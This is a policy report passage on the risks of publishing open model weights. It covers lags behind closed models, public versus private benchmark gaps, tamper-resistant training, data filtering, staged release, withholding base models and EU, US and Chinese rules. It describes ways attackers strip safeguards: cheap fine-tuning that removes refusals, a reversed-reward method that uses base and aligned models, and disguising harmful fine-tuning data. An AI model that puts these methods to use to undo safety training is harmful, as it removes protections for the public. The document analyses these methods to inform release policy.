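The result also depends on what the developer compares its model with. When Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Taken literally, that frontier includes closed models, so a model that only equals the best of them meets the standard. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model. But people who misuse a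 closed model risk detection and a ban. An open model of equal ability removes that risk, so it can help an attacker a great deal even if it doesn't extend the frontier.

The size of this addition depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. It had found an average lag of four months in general ability since the start of the year.

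These figures vary with the test. In Amazon (2026), the announcement of the company's open model Ergo, a comparison of coding ability gives a striking example:

| Model | Weights | Public coding test (DeepSWE) | Amazon's private coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

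The open models led on the public test and were at least 15 points behind on the private one. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests of various abilities, where open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Models can do well on public tests partly because similar questions were in their training data. A developer that judges marginal risk from public tests alone could therefore believe open models have caught up when they haven't.

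Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate limits on Anthropic's closed Mythos model. This is persuasive if the aim is to keep Mythos's abilities from attackers permanently, but less so if the aim is to give defenders a head start, because even a six-month lag lets them use the stronger models first to find and fix flaws.

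### Requiring protection above a danger threshold

Another approach is to set a threshold for dangerous ability. Developers could publish the weights of a model above it only with protection that survives modification, which means either proven tamper resistance or evidence that the model never learned the dangerous material. This rule places no burden on the great majority of open models and doesn't let a series of small steps cross the threshold unnoticed.

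The threshold has to apply to the model without its safeguards, because otherwise a dangerous model could stay below it just by refusing harmful requests. Current tamper-resistant training would not be enough for models above the threshold, since independent tests have found that it withstands several hundred steps of fine-tuning at best. For now, a rule requiring strong tamper resistance would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most dangerous models. Supporters can reply that the rule should have this effect until better defences exist, and that it would give developers a reason to pay for the research. Casper and colleagues point out that private companies currently have little incentive to fund it.

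Data filtering is more promising for specialised biology, where *Deep Ignorance* found that it outlasted other defences, but only if the filter is thorough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused a filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the text evidently hadn't left it ignorant of the subject.

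A regulator would also need a way to confirm that a developer had filtered its data. A developer could in principle provide a cryptographic proof that it left certain documents out of training, without revealing the rest of its data. Casper and colleagues report that producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters still takes far too much computation. It is more practical to test whether the model can answer questions about the excluded material, both before and after fine-tuning.

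What a developer has to demonstrate before releasing a model depends on the form of release. Amazon has pledged not to deploy frontier models that exceed specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), outside reviewers agreed that an Amazon model was safe to release because of its refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring. Once people have a model's weights, they can fine-tune away the refusals and run it without the filters or monitoring.

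Amazon promotes Ergo's open weights partly by telling customers they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. The pledge is therefore meaningful for Ergo only if Amazon applies it to versions that customers or attackers could make.

Moonshot, by contrast, tried to reduce a dangerous ability before release. Maier praises its frank account of how it measured and deliberately weakened the model's skill at writing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. But Moonshot reported the reduced score only for the model as it had trained it, not for a model that an attacker had trained to regain the skill. Regaining it could take relatively little training because Moonshot kept the general coding skills that hacking depends on. A test like OpenAI's would measure how far an attacker could raise the score.

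Some developers seem to rely neither on refusals nor on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given. For those tasks, an attacker would have no refusals to remove, and so would gain nothing even if safety fine-tuning did make later harmful fine-tuning easier.

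### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a small group of testers and then as a service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The developer can still correct mistakes at any point before the weights are published.

A developer would learn the most about harmful fine-tuning from a trial stage in which outsiders can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Ordinary fine-tuning services try to block harmful data, which encourages attackers to disguise it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing an open release would usually want to leave the trial unrestricted, to see what people would do with the published weights. Attackers would then have little reason to disguise their data. However, a cautious attacker might wait for the weights, so the developer would learn more about careless users and cooperative researchers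 than about the people it fears most.

Moonshot's release included a short stage like this, although the company may have had other reasons for the delay. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own apps and paid service on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Eleven days might be enough to notice an obvious fault, but hardly enough to learn how the model behaves after months of determined fine-tuning. Maier notes that nobody outside the company could check its reported scores until the weights appeared.

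Developers could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on their own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without them. Every token would then require communication between the user's computer and the server, which slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues also discuss publishing a model in encrypted form, but existing methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Ergo has 598 billion.

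All these measures end when the developer publishes the complete weights. After that, the developer can at best try to track copies. One method hides a *watermark*, an identifying signal, in the weights, but tests suggest that fine-tuning or merging models can make current watermarks undetectable. These tools may help researchers study how people use open models, but they don't prevent misuse.

### Withholding the base model

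Keeping the base model private seems like an easy precaution, and there are two arguments for it in the research. The reversed-reward method, which makes a model more harmful than it was before safety training, needs the output of both a base and an aligned model. Hardening the aligned model is also useless if an attacker can fine-tune an unprotected base model instead.

How much protection a developer gains by withholding the base model depends on two attack costs, $A(M)$ for the aligned model and $A(B)$ for the base model. When both models are public, an attacker can choose the cheaper one. If the base model is withheld, the cost is $A(M)$. When the paradox holds in its before-and-after form, $A(M)$ is already the smaller cost, so withholding the base model doesn't change the attacker's cost. Otherwise, it raises the cost by $A(M) - A(B)$. With today's safeguards that increase is tiny,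 because $A(M)$ is often less than a few dollars.

Suppose an attacker must spend $2 to make the aligned model comply, or $1 to make the base model useful for the same purpose. Withholding the base model then raises the cost of the attack by $1. If a future defence raised the cost of making the aligned model comply to $100,000, withholding the base model would add $99,999, while publishing it would let attackers bypass the defence for $1. Withholding the base model therefore makes sense if the aligned model strongly resists tampering, but does very little otherwise.

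TamperBench's mixed results for base and post-trained models support the same conclusion. Without access to the base model, an attacker would have had a slightly worse starting point with Qwen3 and a slightly better one with Llama-3.

Withholding base models blocks the reversed-reward method in its original form only if the attacker can't find a substitute, such as a compatible base model from another family. It can't protect models built on a base that is already public.

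If developers generally withheld base models, it would also be harder to find out whether the paradox is real. Orgad and colleagues needed base models and copies from intermediate stages to investigate whether safety training makes harmful behaviour separable, and comparing $A(M)$ with $A(B)$ requires both models. A developer whose base model contains no especially dangerous knowledge has little to gain from withholding it.

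### The case for releasing openly

People who favour open release can accept that undoing safety training takes few resources and still argue that the benefits of release outweigh the harm, especially for models well below any reasonable danger threshold.

Research on harmful fine-tuning is a strong example of the benefits of releasing weights, because almost everything known about the subject comes from open models. Outsiders froze layers, removed individual weights and compared training stages, none of which a paid service normally allows. A second team also found the failures of TAR and RepNoise because it could run the code and attack the models. Casper and colleagues add that independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier because DeepSeek published R1.

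Competition is another argument for releasing open weights. Businesses can run open models on their own machines, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power in their owners' hands. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automated tasks. If most demand is for such tasks, a rule that held back only the most dangerous models might preserve most of the commercial benefit.

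Moonshot contends that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Organisations that can't send their code to an outside company benefit especially, because they can run an open model themselves. This argument for defence is harder to assess, because attackers get the same model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after the fixes became public but before users received them. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix to everyone, because an attacker needs only one computer that is still exposed. Open models therefore favour defenders most where software makers can deliver fixes quickly.

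Safety training is still worthwhile in an open model, even though it is easy to undo. Most people use a model without modifying it, and refusals protect them and those around them from casual misuse and accidents. A developer who released a model without safety training, hoping to leave attackers no direction to reverse, would give up this protection for a benefit that no experiment has demonstrated.

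### How governments treat open weights

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses *systemic risk*. The law presumes such risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including adversarially, and must assess and reduce the risks, whether or not the weights are open.

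The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it are expected to make their safeguards sufficiently robust against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they plan to release the model. One suggested measure is to withhold the weights at first. The Code thus supports testing after fine-tuning and staged release, without prohibiting open weights.

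EU law places much less responsibility on the person who does the fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the $10^{25}$ threshold, that is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100,000 tokens takes roughly $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about 50 million times less. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour completely while using far less compute than would trigger these duties. Other laws may still punish what the person does with the model.

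In the United States, federal policy documents have encouraged open weights more than they have restricted them. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and prepare to act on it, but not restrict open weights yet. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, calling for a supportive environment for open models and leaving developers to decide whether to publish weights. Neither document set a standard for testing a model after fine-tuning.

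China, home to several leading open-weight developers, proposed new AI export controls in October 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. If the final rules counted publishing weights as an export, a Chinese developer might have to show that its model lacked these abilities. Testing only the released version would not be enough, because someone abroad could fine-tune the model for them the same day.
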